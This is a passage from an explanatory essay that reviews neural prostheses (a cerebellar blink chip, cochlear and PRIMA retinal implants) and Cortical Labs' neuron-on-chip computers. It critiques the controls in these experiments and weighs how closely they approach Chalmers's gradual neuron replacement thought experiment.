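The chip reduced all this to one artificial synapse. When it detected the sound in the activity of the pontine nuclei, it started a signal that represented Purkinje activity. The signal began at a level set by the strength of the synapse and gradually fell. If it dropped below a threshold, the chip stimulated the facial nucleus, which controls the eyelid, and the rat blinked. A weaker synapse made the signal start lower, so the blink came earlier. Sound and puff together weakened the synapse, and sound alone strengthened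 it.

The chip had no output cells to inhibit the inferior olive, so the team used electrical interference, which engineers usually try to eliminate, as a substitute. Each burst of stimulation caused interference that hid any puff signal from the recording electrodes for 150 milliseconds, in effect replacing the feedback connection.

The team tested the system in three rats, with the puff starting 300 milliseconds after the sound.

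| Rat | Sounds detected | Puffs detected | First learned blink | Blink rate late in training | Average delay after sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 71% | 93% | Trial 53 | 45% | 313 ms |
| 20 | 40% | 29% | Trial 56 | 23% | 342 ms |
| 21 | 55% | 43% | Trial 17 | 50% | 169 ms |

Most of the differences came from how well the chip detected the two events. For rat 15, the team recorded the puff signal earlier in its route, where it was clearer. In rat 21, the chip registered a false puff about once a second, so the synapse weakened too much and the blinks came early. When the puffs stopped, the learned blinks disappeared in the other two rats, but rat 21 was still blinking on 10 percent of trials near the end.

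The rats were deeply anaesthetised, and their cerebellums were intact. The anaesthetic prevents learned blinks, so every blink came from the chip. Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014) describe a related device in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* and treat the anaesthetic as a way of inactivating the living circuit. Anaesthesia makes it easier to attribute the blinks to the chip than a lesion would, because tissue spared by a lesion might contribute. But it also left the animals unconscious and their neural signals unusually clean. Hogri and colleagues expect these signals to be harder to detect in an awake rat, whose brain is also processing other sounds and movements.

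The chip also matched natural learning only in part. Natural learning may involve hundreds of thousands of synapses, perhaps millions. The chip controlled whether and when the rat blinked, but the strength and duration of the blink were fixed. The researchers had also set the chip to learn within about 60 trials, although a rat normally needs 300 to 500.

Even so, the cerebellar chip could learn, which the memory prosthesis could not. Hogri and colleagues compare the two devices to different kinds of amnesia. The prosthesis reproduces patterns that the animal has already learned but cannot learn new ones, like a patient with anterograde amnesia. The chip starts without anything the animal learned before, as in retrograde amnesia. A functional isomorph would have to take over the strengths of the old synapses at the moment of replacement, and then change them as the living tissue would have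 done.

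## Cochlear and retinal implants and what their users report

People with cochlear and retinal implants live with an electronic part for years and can describe what they hear or see through it. By contrast, the rats with the cerebellar chip were anaesthetised, and the patients in the memory trials rated pictures instead of describing what the stimulation felt like. A cochlear implant takes over from dead hair cells in the inner ear, and a retinal implant takes over from dead light-sensing cells at the back of the eye. The best evidence about the quality of the experience comes from people with a cochlear implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other, because they can compare the two.

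### From sound to the auditory nerve

In a healthy ear, sound makes a membrane vibrate inside the cochlea, a fluid-filled spiral about the size of a pea. High-pitched sounds move the membrane most near the entrance of the spiral, and low-pitched sounds near the far end. About 3,500 inner hair cells sit along the membrane. When it moves, they release neurotransmitter that makes neurons in the spiral ganglion fire. The fibres of these neurons form the auditory nerve. The pitch a person hears depends partly on which neurons fire and partly on the rhythm of their firing.

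Dead hair cells don't grow back, but many of the ganglion neurons survive. To fit a cochlear implant, a surgeon threads a thin strip of electrodes, usually 12 to 22, into the cochlea. A microphone picks up sound, and a processor splits it into frequency bands and measures the energy in each. Each electrode is assigned to a band and sends pulses of current into the nearby neurons, with stronger pulses when that band contains more energy. In one model with 20 electrodes, a 250-hertz tone falls in the lowest band and activates only the deepest electrode, which delivers 500 pulses a second. If the tone gets louder, each pulse lasts longer.

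Much of the detail in sound is lost because current spreads through the fluid in the cochlea, so neighbouring electrodes excite overlapping groups of neurons. Dorman, Natale and Stohl (2026), in *Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants*, estimate that users' frequency resolution is about ten times poorer than normal and that they can distinguish fewer steps of loudness. The electrode strip also does not reach the far end of the cochlea's spiral. With a 28-millimetre strip, the deepest electrode sits on average beside neurons that would normally respond to about 410 hertz, or about 730 hertz with a shorter strip. The low frequencies of a voice therefore reach neurons that used to signal higher ones, which would make voices sound as if they came from smaller people if position alone determined pitch.

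### Silicon in place of light-sensing cells

Age-related macular degeneration can destroy the photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells, in the centre of the retina. In the advanced form called geographic atrophy, this leaves a blind patch where a person looks to read or recognise a face, though blurry side vision remains. Most of the retina's other cells survive, including the bipolar cells, which normally receive the photoreceptors' signals.

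The PRIMA implant is a silicon chip 2 millimetres wide and 0.03 millimetres thick, which a surgeon slides under the blind patch. It has 378 pixels, each a tenth of a millimetre across. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector in the glasses casts the image onto the chip in near-infrared light, which the surviving photoreceptors cannot detect. Ordinary light would be too dim to power the pixels, according to *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system*. Each pixel works like a solar cell, turning the light into a pulse of current 30 times a second, with longer pulses for brighter parts of the image. The current changes the voltage of the nearby bipolar cells, which pass the signal on through the living retina.

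A photoreceptor converts light into a voltage change, which it signals by releasing neurotransmitter. As Palanker, Le Mer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients*, the pixel converts light with light-sensitive diodes and uses an electric field in place of the synapse. It releases no neurotransmitter, so it is a functional substitute only at a fairly coarse grain. In preclinical experiments, the retina's later processing still remained mostly normal. For example, it adapted to static images and responded separately to light turning on and off.

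Five patients received the chip in this first study. One moved during surgery, so the chip ended up in the layer behind the retina, and that patient saw only blurred light. The other four saw shapes in a single whitish-yellow, described in the study as "sun-color". The chip has one kind of pixel, compared with the three kinds of cone cell that a natural retina uses for colour vision.

The team also tested whether patients could use their new central vision together with their natural side vision. They showed a green bar on a large screen, for natural sight, and a second bar only on the infrared display inside the glasses, then asked for the direction and colour of both. The three patients tested got the directions right 92 to 100 percent of the time, whether they used one eye or both, so they evidently saw the electronic and natural images together in one scene.

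### The PRIMA trial

*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger trial with 38 patients at 17 clinics in five European countries. Their average age was 79. After a year, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable, which left 32 to test. Of these, 30 could see something in the formerly blind patch. On a standard letter chart, 26 of the 32 read at least 10 more letters with the glasses than before surgery. The average gain was about 25 letters, or five lines of the chart, and the largest was 59.

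The glasses can magnify the image up to 12 times, which accounts for much of the gain. Without magnification, the patients' average acuity through the implant was about 20/417, meaning they had to be 20 feet from something a person with normal sight could make out from 417 feet. This is almost exactly the limit set by the size of the pixels, and about as sharp as the side vision they already had. So the chip restored sight to a blind area, and the zoom made that sight sharp enough for reading. The unmagnified figure is the relevant one for comparing electronic cells with natural ones.

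The trial had no control group, and the manufacturer, Science Corporation, analysed the data. But the patients' acuity without the glasses was the same as before surgery, so general improvement or practice with the chart can't explain the result. At home, 27 of the 32 used the device to read letters, numbers or words, and 22 reported medium to high satisfaction. Scores on a questionnaire about how poor sight affected their lives did not change, although the trial was too small to detect a modest change.

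Nineteen patients had 26 serious adverse events, most often raised pressure in the eye. Four were severe, including a detached retina and a hole in the retina. Most of the 26 events happened within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those cleared up within another two. The damaged area of the retina grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes, compared with 2.5 in the other eyes. The team attributes the difference to the surgery. Average natural acuity in the treated eye did not fall.

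In July 2026, Science Corp. received approval to sell PRIMA in Europe, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*. In October, the company announced three-year results, with an average gain of 29 letters and stable natural vision (Science Corp., 2026). But only 18 of the original 38 patients took the three-year sight test, and those who had done well may have been more likely to stay in the study. American approval was still pending.

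### Matching one ear to the other

PRIMA patients can compare the implant only with their damaged side vision or with memories of normal sight. A person with an implant in one deaf ear and normal hearing in the other can compare the two directly. Dorman and his colleagues have worked with such people for over a decade. The experimenter plays a clean recording of a sentence, such as "The sun is finally shining", directly into the implant through a cable. The experimenter then plays the same sentence to the normal ear, and the listener says how it would have to change to sound like the implant.

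The experimenter can raise or lower the voice's pitch, flatten its melody, cut out high or low frequencies, blur the differences between frequencies, or add a metallic ring. Another setting shifts the formants, the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth. Higher formants suggest a shorter throat and so a smaller speaker. The experimenter alternates between the two ears until the listener is satisfied or there are no options left. The listener then rates the match, with 10 meaning perfect.

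Nobody else can hear the implant to check a rating of 9.5, so Dorman and colleagues tried the procedure on people with two normal ears. They played an altered sentence to one ear as a stand-in for the implant, and an experimenter who did not know the alterations helped the listener match it in the other ear. The team judged that most matches rated 9.5 or higher came close to the originals.

*Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant* (Dorman, Natale and colleagues, 2024) describes the ten best matches from 30 users with 28-millimetre strips, all of which scored at least 9.5. Five of the matches had a narrow range of frequencies, usually with a good deal of blurring, which makes speech sound muffled. One of these five users, a 55-year-old man, gave a 10 to a sentence with nothing below 400 or above 1,000 hertz, a much narrower range than an old telephone line carried. Four other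 matches had a wide range and little or no blurring, so those users' implants probably sounded fairly clean. All ten users had strips of the same length and similar processing, and the team can't yet explain why their matches differed.

Perfect scores were rare, either because the software lacked some of the necessary adjustments or because electrical stimulation produces sensations that no ordinary sound can. A professional sound engineer's result gives some support to the first explanation. She reached 10 with music software, and her match included a constant low hum at 174 hertz and compressed loudness, which few other listeners would have known to ask for.

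Music is harder for implant users than speech. Dennison, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech*, tested 11 users, most of whom had normal or nearly normal hearing in the other ear. On average, participants scored speech matches at 9.3 and music matches at 6.7. One participant scored a piano melody at 0 because no adjustment made it resemble what he heard through the implant. Several heard a monotone instead of a tune. A melody depends on small differences in pitch, and *Abnormal Pitch Perception Produced by Cochlear Implant Stimulation* estimates that the smallest difference users can detect is at least 24 times larger than in normal hearing.

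Even a single pure tone can sound different through a cochlear implant. In *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*, Marozeau, Gnansia and colleagues (2020) played pure tones into the implants of ten adults who were deaf in one ear and had them adjust a sound in the other ear to match. On average, they matched a 250-hertz tone to one of 506 hertz, about an octave too high, and a 1,050-hertz tone to one of 901 hertz. When they could also add overtones, they usually did, choosing a sound with five or six components on average. The tones they heard through the implant were richer and brighter than pure tones, although their ratings suggest that few of the matches were exact.

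### When the implant begins to sound normal

New cochlear implant users often complain about the sound. Dorman and colleagues summarise a survey of 255 users in Hanover, who most often described the sound in their first weeks as "computer-like", "treble-y", "metallic" and "Mickey Mouse-like". About 20 percent said it was clear at first, compared with 66 percent at the time of the survey, after an average of four to eight years with the implant. Far fewer used words for a high-pitched sound by then. Users described the first weeks from memory, so they may have exaggerated the change, but their early descriptions match what clinicians hear from new patients.

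Dorman, Natale and colleagues followed five women with short electrode strips to find out whether the brain had corrected the sound (*Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, 2022). The women made a first match about 8 months after activation, on average, and a second after about 35 months. They also described how the implant had sounded at activation, from memory, and how it sounded at the second match. The last two columns of the table give the upward shifts they needed in the normal ear at the first and second match.

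| User | At activation | At second match | Formants | Voice pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chipmunk-like, distorted, muffled | Clear, lush, normal | 150, then 100 Hz | 80, then 80 Hz |
| 2 | Computer-like, grungy, metallic | Clear, normal, tinny | 100, then 140 Hz | 10, then 10 Hz |
| 3 | Chipmunk-like, distorted, tinny | Boomy, normal, spacious | 320, then 320 Hz | 10, then 10 Hz |
| 4 | Blurred, computer-like, nasal | Blurred, computer-like, Mickey Mouse-like | 0, then 500 Hz | 0, then 50 Hz |
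| 5 | Chipmunk-like, metallic, muffled | Blanketed, normal, warm | 80, then 0 Hz | 30, then 30 Hz |

Four of the five now called the sound normal, but the matches were hardly closer to normal than before. The first woman had described the sound as clear, crisp and rich, but her second match, which she rated 9.8, raised a man's voice by 80 hertz, roughly into a woman's range. It also kept only a quarter of the voice's melody, removed everything below 400 hertz, and added heavy blurring and a metallic ring.

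Dorman and colleagues suggest that the distortions are still present in her hearing but no longer stand out. The brain processes familiar and unfamiliar voices differently, and after three years the implant's version of a voice is familiar. "Normal" may also just mean "what I'm used to". In either case, these women could identify the distortions in detail once they had a clean sound for comparison, whereas Joe in Chalmers's story can never discover his mistake. The gap between their words and their matches is still a reason to be cautious about unaided reports, and it bears on whether reports could ever reveal a loss of experience during neuron replacement.

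Other aspects of hearing do adapt. Carlyon, Guérit and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Chronic Stimulation and Stimulus Level on Temporal Processing*, tested users on the day of activation and again two and six months later. At first, users could tell two pulse rates apart if one was about 23 percent faster. After two months they needed a difference of only 16 percent, and this threshold then levelled off. Mismatched electrode positions hurt speech understanding most in the early months, according to *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes*. The pitch users hear from an electrode can also drift, in some users by as much as two octaves over the first few years. Marozeau and colleagues found that between 3 and 12 months, users lowered the base frequency of their most complex matches from 552 to 264 hertz, but their simple pitch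 matches did not change significantly.

Some people never seem to hear the upward shift. One man's deepest working electrode lay beside neurons that normally respond to 957 hertz, yet he matched the pitch it produced to 109 hertz. He said speech had not sounded too high even on the first day. His brain may have relied on the rhythm of the pulses rather than their position.

### Changing the device changes the sound

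Apart from such exceptions, the limits users notice match the limits of the devices fairly well. Short electrode strips don't reach the low-frequency end of the cochlea, and their users tend to hear voices as higher-pitched. PRIMA transmits no colour, and its patients see a single colour, about as sharply as its pixels allow.

Comparisons between different people are imperfect because different manufacturers' implants also process sound differently. A better test is to change how the device works in the same person. In five users with long strips, Dorman's team switched off the deepest electrodes and sent their bands to the remaining ones. The matches shifted upwards, by as much as 150 hertz for the formants or 20 hertz for the voice. In two users with short strips, they steered current to create a virtual electrode deeper than the last real one, and the formants came down by about 100 hertz.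 In another experiment, 18 users rated how muffled a man's voice sounded, from 0 to 10. The largest boost tested in the middle frequencies lowered the average rating from 5.9 to 2.1. In *Matching the pitch perception of the cochlear implanted ear*, Tóth, Németh and colleagues (2023) used pitch comparisons between the ears of 12 users to reassign the bands, and Dennison and colleagues note that this improved how the users judged their hearing.

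Some users also keep a little natural low-frequency hearing in the implanted ear, and surgeons often protect it by stopping the strip short of the region that provides it. In seven such people, adding this natural hearing to the implant generally made the matches less distorted, for instance by lowering the voice or restoring some of its melody. The two sources combined in one ear, much as PRIMA's central vision combined with natural side vision.

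Alternating between the ears partly resembles Chalmers's switch, because one attentive person repeatedly hears the same sentence through a living pathway and then through a partly electronic one. Cochlear implant users notice a difference, but this is not evidence that silicon degrades experience. Chalmers predicts identical experience only for a functional isomorph, and a dozen electrodes cannot make the auditory nerve fire as thousands of hair cells would. A biological naturalist would expect the same differences because the living brain receives a different signal. Both Chalmers and the biological naturalist would also expect the difference to shrink as the device improves.

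### How far in the implants reach

Both implants replace the first stage of sensing. The auditory nerve, most of the retina and the whole brain are still alive. Most theories of consciousness locate the basis of experience in the brain, usually in or around the cortex. People who lose their hair cells can still imagine a tune or hear one in a dream, so hair cells do not seem to be part of what sustains the experience itself. A biological naturalist can therefore accept everything implant users say, even if a future implant sounds perfect.

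Cortical visual implants bypass the eye and the optic nerve by directly stimulating neurons in the visual area at the back of the brain. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that its surgeons had placed a wireless device of this kind in a third blind patient (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). The developers compare the result to looking at the world through the holes of a colander. It may help with simple visually guided tasks, but not with reading or recognising faces. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has a cortical device called Blindsight. In December, Musk said that it would soon be implanted in a person for the first time (Delgado, 2026, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*).

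These devices stimulate the cortex but do not replace any of it. They supply the signal that would normally come from the eye, and the living neurons around the electrodes still have to turn that signal into sight. A person blinded by damage to the visual cortex itself would probably gain nothing from one.

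## Computers built from human neurons on chips

Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, adds living cells to a machine, whereas most hybrids so far put electronics into living tissue. Its CL1 is a computer that contains a culture of human neurons. Conventional software handles both the input to the cells and the output from them, so when a CL1 plays a game, its performance could come from the neurons, the software or both. Experimenters can investigate this by disabling or replacing one part at a time and seeing how the score changes.

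### Inside a CL1

The neurons begin as skin or blood cells from adult donors. Technicians turn these into stem cells and then into neurons, which grow on a flat array of about 60 electrodes. A life-support system keeps the cells alive for up to six months by controlling the temperature and gases and filtering out waste, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). The company shipped its first 115 units in 2025. The CL1's forerunner, DishBrain, was a culture of about 800,000 cells that learned to play the arcade game Pong, according to WNYC's *Brain cells in a lab dish learn to play Pong*.

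A program called an encoder turns the state of a game into electrical pulses on chosen electrodes. The neurons respond with spikes, and a second program, the decoder, converts the number or timing of those spikes into a move. The system then stimulates the cells again, using a different signal depending on whether the move was good or bad.

A culture of neurons isn't motivated by winning, so the feedback relies on a theory called the free energy principle. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) summarises the underlying assumption that populations of neurons tend to reduce uncertainty. The cells therefore receive predictable stimulation after a good move and unpredictable stimulation after a bad one. If the assumption is right, they should gradually change in ways that reduce the unpredictable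 stimulation.

*CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that connects a user's program to the cells. If the electrode is free, a pulse begins 80 to 120 millionths of a second after the program sends the command. The same program can also run on a simulator with no cells. The simulator was meant as a convenience for developers, but experimenters can also use it for controls by replacing the culture with artificial spikes and leaving the rest of the program unchanged.

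### Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. The character wandered, fired its weapon clumsily and often died, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote and published the code.

*The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) describes how one program converts the screen image and the distances to nearby walls into stimulation. The CL1 applies the pulses and sends back spike counts, and a second program, the decoder, maps the counts to game actions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, running on an ordinary computer, adjusts both programs to earn more reward. Cole warned in his notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to play the game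 by itself and make little use of the neurons.

He therefore built in two controls, defined in *encoder decoder*, a page of the project's documentation. One replaces all the spike counts with zeros, as if the cells had stopped firing, and the other replaces them with random values. Another page, *doom neuron*, reports that the system learned nothing in either condition, but it gives no figures.

This result shows less than it seems to. The version in the video used a linear decoder with no bias, so each action's score was just a weighted sum of spike counts. If every count is zero, every score is zero whatever the weights are, and the system picks its actions at random. The learning algorithm can't change the weights either, because it adjusts each weight in proportion to the count it multiplies. The silent condition was therefore bound to fail, and the random condition could hardly have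 done much better, since random numbers carry no information about where the enemies are.

The two controls do establish that information about the game reached the decoder only through the cells, but a copper wire would pass the same test. The encoder could learn to stimulate the left side of the dish whenever an enemy appears on the left. The cells there would fire, and the decoder would read this as a command to turn left. Silencing the cells would then ruin the performance, even though the encoder had done all the learning and the cells had only relayed its choice.

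To tell whether the neurons are learning or only relaying signals, an experimenter has to freeze the software and see whether the score still improves. The *doom neuron* page reports that rewards improved during testing with the encoder's weights frozen. But it mentions only the encoder, so the improvement may have come from the decoder if that was still learning.

In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) repeated the controls without any neurons. He ran the episodes on a rented graphics processor and counted how many scored above a threshold. With the signal intact, 27 percent did, compared with 7 percent when it was random and 8 percent when it was silent. He concluded, correctly, that the decoder is not ignoring its input. But since these runs used no neurons, the "intact" signal must also have come from software. An entirely electronic version of the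 system therefore made some progress, which if anything makes the cells in the video look less necessary.

### A grid world with fixed software

Cortical Labs itself, working with the Honda Research Institute Europe, made the most careful attempt to isolate the neurons' contribution. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used software that could not learn during a trial, so any lasting improvement had to come from the cells.

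The task takes place on a grid of six by six squares. A simulated agent looks for food by following its smell and can move forward, turn left or turn right. Its sensor gives one of three values, −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and 1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The encoder turns this value $x$ into a rate of stimulation:

$$F(x) = F_{min} + (F_{max} - F_{min})\,\frac{x - x_{min}}{x_{max} - x_{min}}$$

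When the stimulation rate ranges from 4 to 60 pulses a second, food on the left produces 4, food ahead 32, and food on the right 60. The input electrodes are all in the middle of the array and deliver the same pulses. The decoder counts spikes in three regions around the edge, one for each action, and chooses the action whose region is most active relative to its usual level. To succeed, the culture has to turn differences in the stimulation rate at the centre into activity at different places on the edge, without help from the software.

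After a move that brought the agent food or a stronger smell, the cells received five short bursts at 100 pulses a second. After any other move they received random pulses. The team tried 1,296 settings of the stimulation on 26 cultures, for more than 4,000 hours in total. They shortlisted 64 settings for longer tests and ended with 12 that consistently beat the controls.

Two of the controls replaced the cells' output with other spikes. One used simulated random spikes, and the other replayed recordings of a culture's spontaneous activity, which have the natural bursts and rhythms of living neurons but can't respond to anything. In the test with five episodes of 30 moves, the best settings scored 5.6 times as much as the replayed activity. So the higher score depended on spikes from cells that were receiving the stimulation, not just on spikes from living cells.

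For the same test, Zhou and colleagues report how often the decoded action matched the correct one. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| Condition | Episode 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Worst 1% of settings | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Best 1%, actions shuffled | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
| Fluid without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

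The dish without cells tests whether the electronics alone could have guided the agent. Stimulating electrodes can cause interference on the recording electrodes, which a decoder might count as spikes. If this interference had been guiding the agent, the agent would have performed just as well without neurons. Instead, it performed far worse than guessing, probably because there were so few spikes to count.

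For the shuffled condition, the team took the recordings from the best settings and reassigned the three regions to the wrong actions. The team treats the flat result as evidence that performance depended on the right mapping, but the average in the table adds no independent evidence of this. Three regions can be assigned to three actions in six ways, and whichever region is most active at a given moment, exactly two of the six make it the correct choice. The average over all six is therefore always one third. When the true assignment does better than that, the other five must do worse on average, even if the true one was just lucky.

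In one shuffle, the team exchanged left and right but kept the forward region, and agreement still rose from 33 to 41 percent. The cultures mostly improved at choosing when to go forward, and they seem to have learned much less about which way to turn.

Selection is also a problem, because the top row shows the best 1 percent of settings, chosen by score, and with enough noisy trials some will do well by chance. Such luck should raise all five episodes by about the same amount on average, so it does not easily explain a late rise. Still, agreement was close to guessing for four episodes, and nearly all the improvement is in the fifth. The best evidence against a selection effect is that the team again found learning when it tried the chosen settings on different cultures in different sessions. The experiment lacks a control group of cells that receive the same feedback at moments unrelated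 to their moves. If those cells improved as well, the feedback would not be what taught them.

The paper also compares the cultures with a DQN, a standard learning program based on a small artificial neural network. The cultures scored 1.25 times as much over the five episodes. This only compares speed over 150 moves, and with up to 200 times as many episodes the DQN reached about three quarters of the maximum score. A conventional program could find the food with three lines of code, because the sensor signal almost directly indicates the right move. The experiment is still useful because the cells have to translate that signal into a move, and on balance it is fair evidence that they did some of the translating.

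### Telling a 0 from a 1

Schottlender and colleagues, at Dresden University of Technology, used a CL1 in Melbourne over the internet to classify handwritten digits. They shrank each image to 16 pixels, one for each input electrode. A pixel's brightness affected the spacing of the pulses in a short burst. First, they gave the culture known digits and trained a decoder on its responses. They then stopped training the decoder and gave the culture feedback after each answer.

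The best session reached 95.6 percent accuracy at distinguishing zeros from ones, but the decoder had already scored 91.9 percent before the culture received any feedback. Until then, the culture only had to respond differently to two patterns of stimulation, and the decoder classified the digits from those responses. The cells' learning can therefore account for at most the remaining 3.7 points, and that comparison comes from the best of 55 sessions with this type of encoding, all on one culture. Under the other encodings, accuracy was lower with feedback than without it. With four digits, the best method reached 50.6 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

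The paper reports no runs without cells or with random spikes. It would also be useful to compare the results with the same kind of decoder trained directly on the 16 pixels. Only the zero has a hole in the middle, so a simple program would probably do very well, and the culture may even have made the problem harder.

In *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, McRae (2026) reports a similar result with organoids, small balls of tissue grown from stem cells. Human forebrain organoids about a millimetre wide processed touch signals from Braille characters, with an accuracy of up to 83 percent when several were combined. This accuracy measures how well the tissue's responses preserve the differences between characters. It does not by itself show that the tissue learned to recognise them, so the word "read" in the title somewhat overstates the result.

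### More cells and more machines

In August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs showed a rack of 20 CL1 units to about 80 guests. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports that each unit uses about 25 watts. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that the rack has about 16 million neurons, or 800,000 per unit, and compares the total to a frog's brain.

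That figure is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues placed at most 200,000 neurons on each chip, and at that density the rack would hold 4 million. More importantly, each unit has its own sealed culture, so fibres cannot grow between units. The rack therefore contains 20 small, separate networks rather than one large network like a frog's. IO+ points out that the rack has no published benchmarks, so nobody outside the project can tell how much useful work it does for the electricity it uses.

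In October, Cortical Labs announced HIVE, which connects 15 units. It is meant to overcome the differences between individual cultures, according to MATR's *Linking 15 Biological Computers Surpasses Conventional AI Performance* (2026). WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) reports that the group beat both a single unit and a common AI program in the company's preliminary results. The linked chips divided tasks between them, according to Thompson's *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (2026).

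A group of cultures can outperform its individual members even if the neurons don't change. Suppose each of 15 cultures picks the right one of two answers 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A program that takes the majority answer will be right 79 percent of the time. The extra 19 points come from the program pooling the answers. Showing that the neurons cooperate would require comparing HIVE with the same 15 cultures working separately, with a program that only counts their votes. It would also help to test 15 sources of random spikes in the same arrangement.

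The company has also used neurons to direct a robot dog towards a target on a simple map (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*). Brett Kagan, the head of Cortical Labs, says that robots are already very good at physical control and that the hard part is deciding where and when to act. The neurons presumably choose a direction while ordinary software moves the legs. Their role may be about the same as in the grid experiment, though a dog walking to its target looks far more impressive than a dot on a grid. The company does not appear to have published controls for the dog. An obvious one would be to give the dog the replayed spikes from the grid experiment and count how often it still reached the target.

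None of these experiments tests whether the cultures feel anything.

### Implants that carry living neurons

Engineers can also put such a mixture into a brain. A biohybrid implant rests on the brain's surface and carries living neurons, which grow fibres into the tissue below and form synapses there. The electronics only have to communicate with the neurons on the device. Ordinary electrodes affect whichever cells are near them, and pushing thousands of them into the cortex damages tissue.

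In 2024, Science Corporation, the company behind the PRIMA retinal implant, reported testing this idea in mice. It used a separate implant carrying neurons modified to fire in response to light. When the device shone light on them, the mice could use the resulting activity as a cue in a simple two-choice task. There were no human results at that point.

Here too, the added neurons may not be responsible for a mouse's success, because the mouse might notice the light itself or its warmth. A convincing test therefore needs animals whose implants shine the same light on cells that do not respond to it. If those mice fail the task and the others succeed, the signal must have passed through the added neurons.

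These implants add neurons to the brain without replacing any of its own. Their designers chose living cells because a neuron can form synapses with many others and keep adjusting them, which electronic parts still do poorly.

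## How close the cases come to gradual replacement

The table compares the main cases with the six conditions for a real version of the thought experiment. "Forward only" means that the device receives signals from living tissue and sends its own signals to other tissue, but gets little or nothing back from the cells it drives.

| Case | Removal | Match | Two-way coupling | Graded series | Central location | Subject who can report |
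|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic neuron in a lobster | Yes | Burst rhythm | Yes | One step | No | No |
| Silicon copy of a rat neuron | No | Voltage good, spike timing weak | No | No | Never installed | No |
| Chip for half of a neuron culture | Disconnected, still alive | Timing of bursts | Yes | One step | No | No |
| ReplaceNet | No | Rough spike timing | No | 0 to 50%, on recordings only | No | No |
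| Chip for CA3 in a cut slice | Output cut | Summed voltage | Forward only | One step | No, tissue in a dish | No |
| Memory prosthesis, drugged rats | Partly blocked | Success on a task | Forward only | One step | Debatable | No |
| Memory prosthesis, patients | No | Predicted spikes, task scores | Forward only, or none | No | Debatable | Yes |
| Cerebellar chip | Silenced by anaesthetic | Timing of a blink | Forward only | One step | No | No |
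| Cochlear and retinal implants | Cells already dead | Coarse sensory signal | No, input comes from outside | No | No | Yes |
| CL1 | No | None attempted | Yes | No | No | No |

The lobster circuit and the divided culture come closest to combining removal with two-way coupling, but neither has a subject who can report experience. People with cochlear and retinal implants can, but their devices replace an early stage of sensing. The memory patients had electrodes deep in the brain and could have described their experience, but the researchers removed no neurons.

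Ethics explains much of this pattern. An experimenter can destroy healthy neurons in a lobster's ganglion and insert electrodes into the ones that remain. Surgeons treat disease or restore lost functions in people, so they either leave working tissue alone or operate after it has died.

A graded series is the feature of gradual replacement that these cases most lack. Nobody appears to have replaced one part of a living circuit with electronics, confirmed that the circuit still worked, and then replaced the next part.

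### Seven percent of a brain

The electronic neuron replaced one of the 14 cells in the lobster's pyloric circuit, or about 7 percent. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the same share would be about six billion cells. That is less than the tenth of the brain that Chalmers exchanges in the dancing qualia argument.

Current brain implants are nowhere near the scale of gradual replacement. As of June 2026, according to Live in the Future, Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and about 21 users, Paradromics' has 421 electrodes and one user, and Synchron's, which sits in a blood vessel, has 16 electrodes and about ten users. The record for a single human brain appears to be the 4,096 electrodes that Precision Neuroscience announced in 2024, according to PC Gamer. Even if each electrode could take over one neuron, replacing six billion neurons would require about six million Neuralink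 implants. Precision's electrode count would have to double more than 20 times to reach that number of neurons.

*A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) describes a denser chip, flexible and 12 millimetres wide, that rests on the brain's surface and recorded from monkeys for up to two months. It can record from only 1,024 of its electrodes at once, because its radio link can't carry more. It can also stimulate through more than 16,000, according to Tech Briefs' *A Wireless, Ultra-Thin Brain–Computer Interface for Restoring Function*. If each square millimetre of cortex contains very roughly 100,000 neurons, about five million lie under the electrodes, or 5,000 for every recording channel. The chip uses up to 64 milliwatts, nearly 90 percent of what a safety guideline on heat allows for an implant of that area, so adding many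 more channels would require making each one more efficient.

Heat from the artificial neurons themselves would also be a problem. Six billion copies of the silicon respiratory neuron, at 139 billionths of a watt each, would use about 850 watts, more than 40 times as much as a whole living brain. The true figure might be much lower, since the silicon neuron was firing 240 times a second and most neurons fire far less often.

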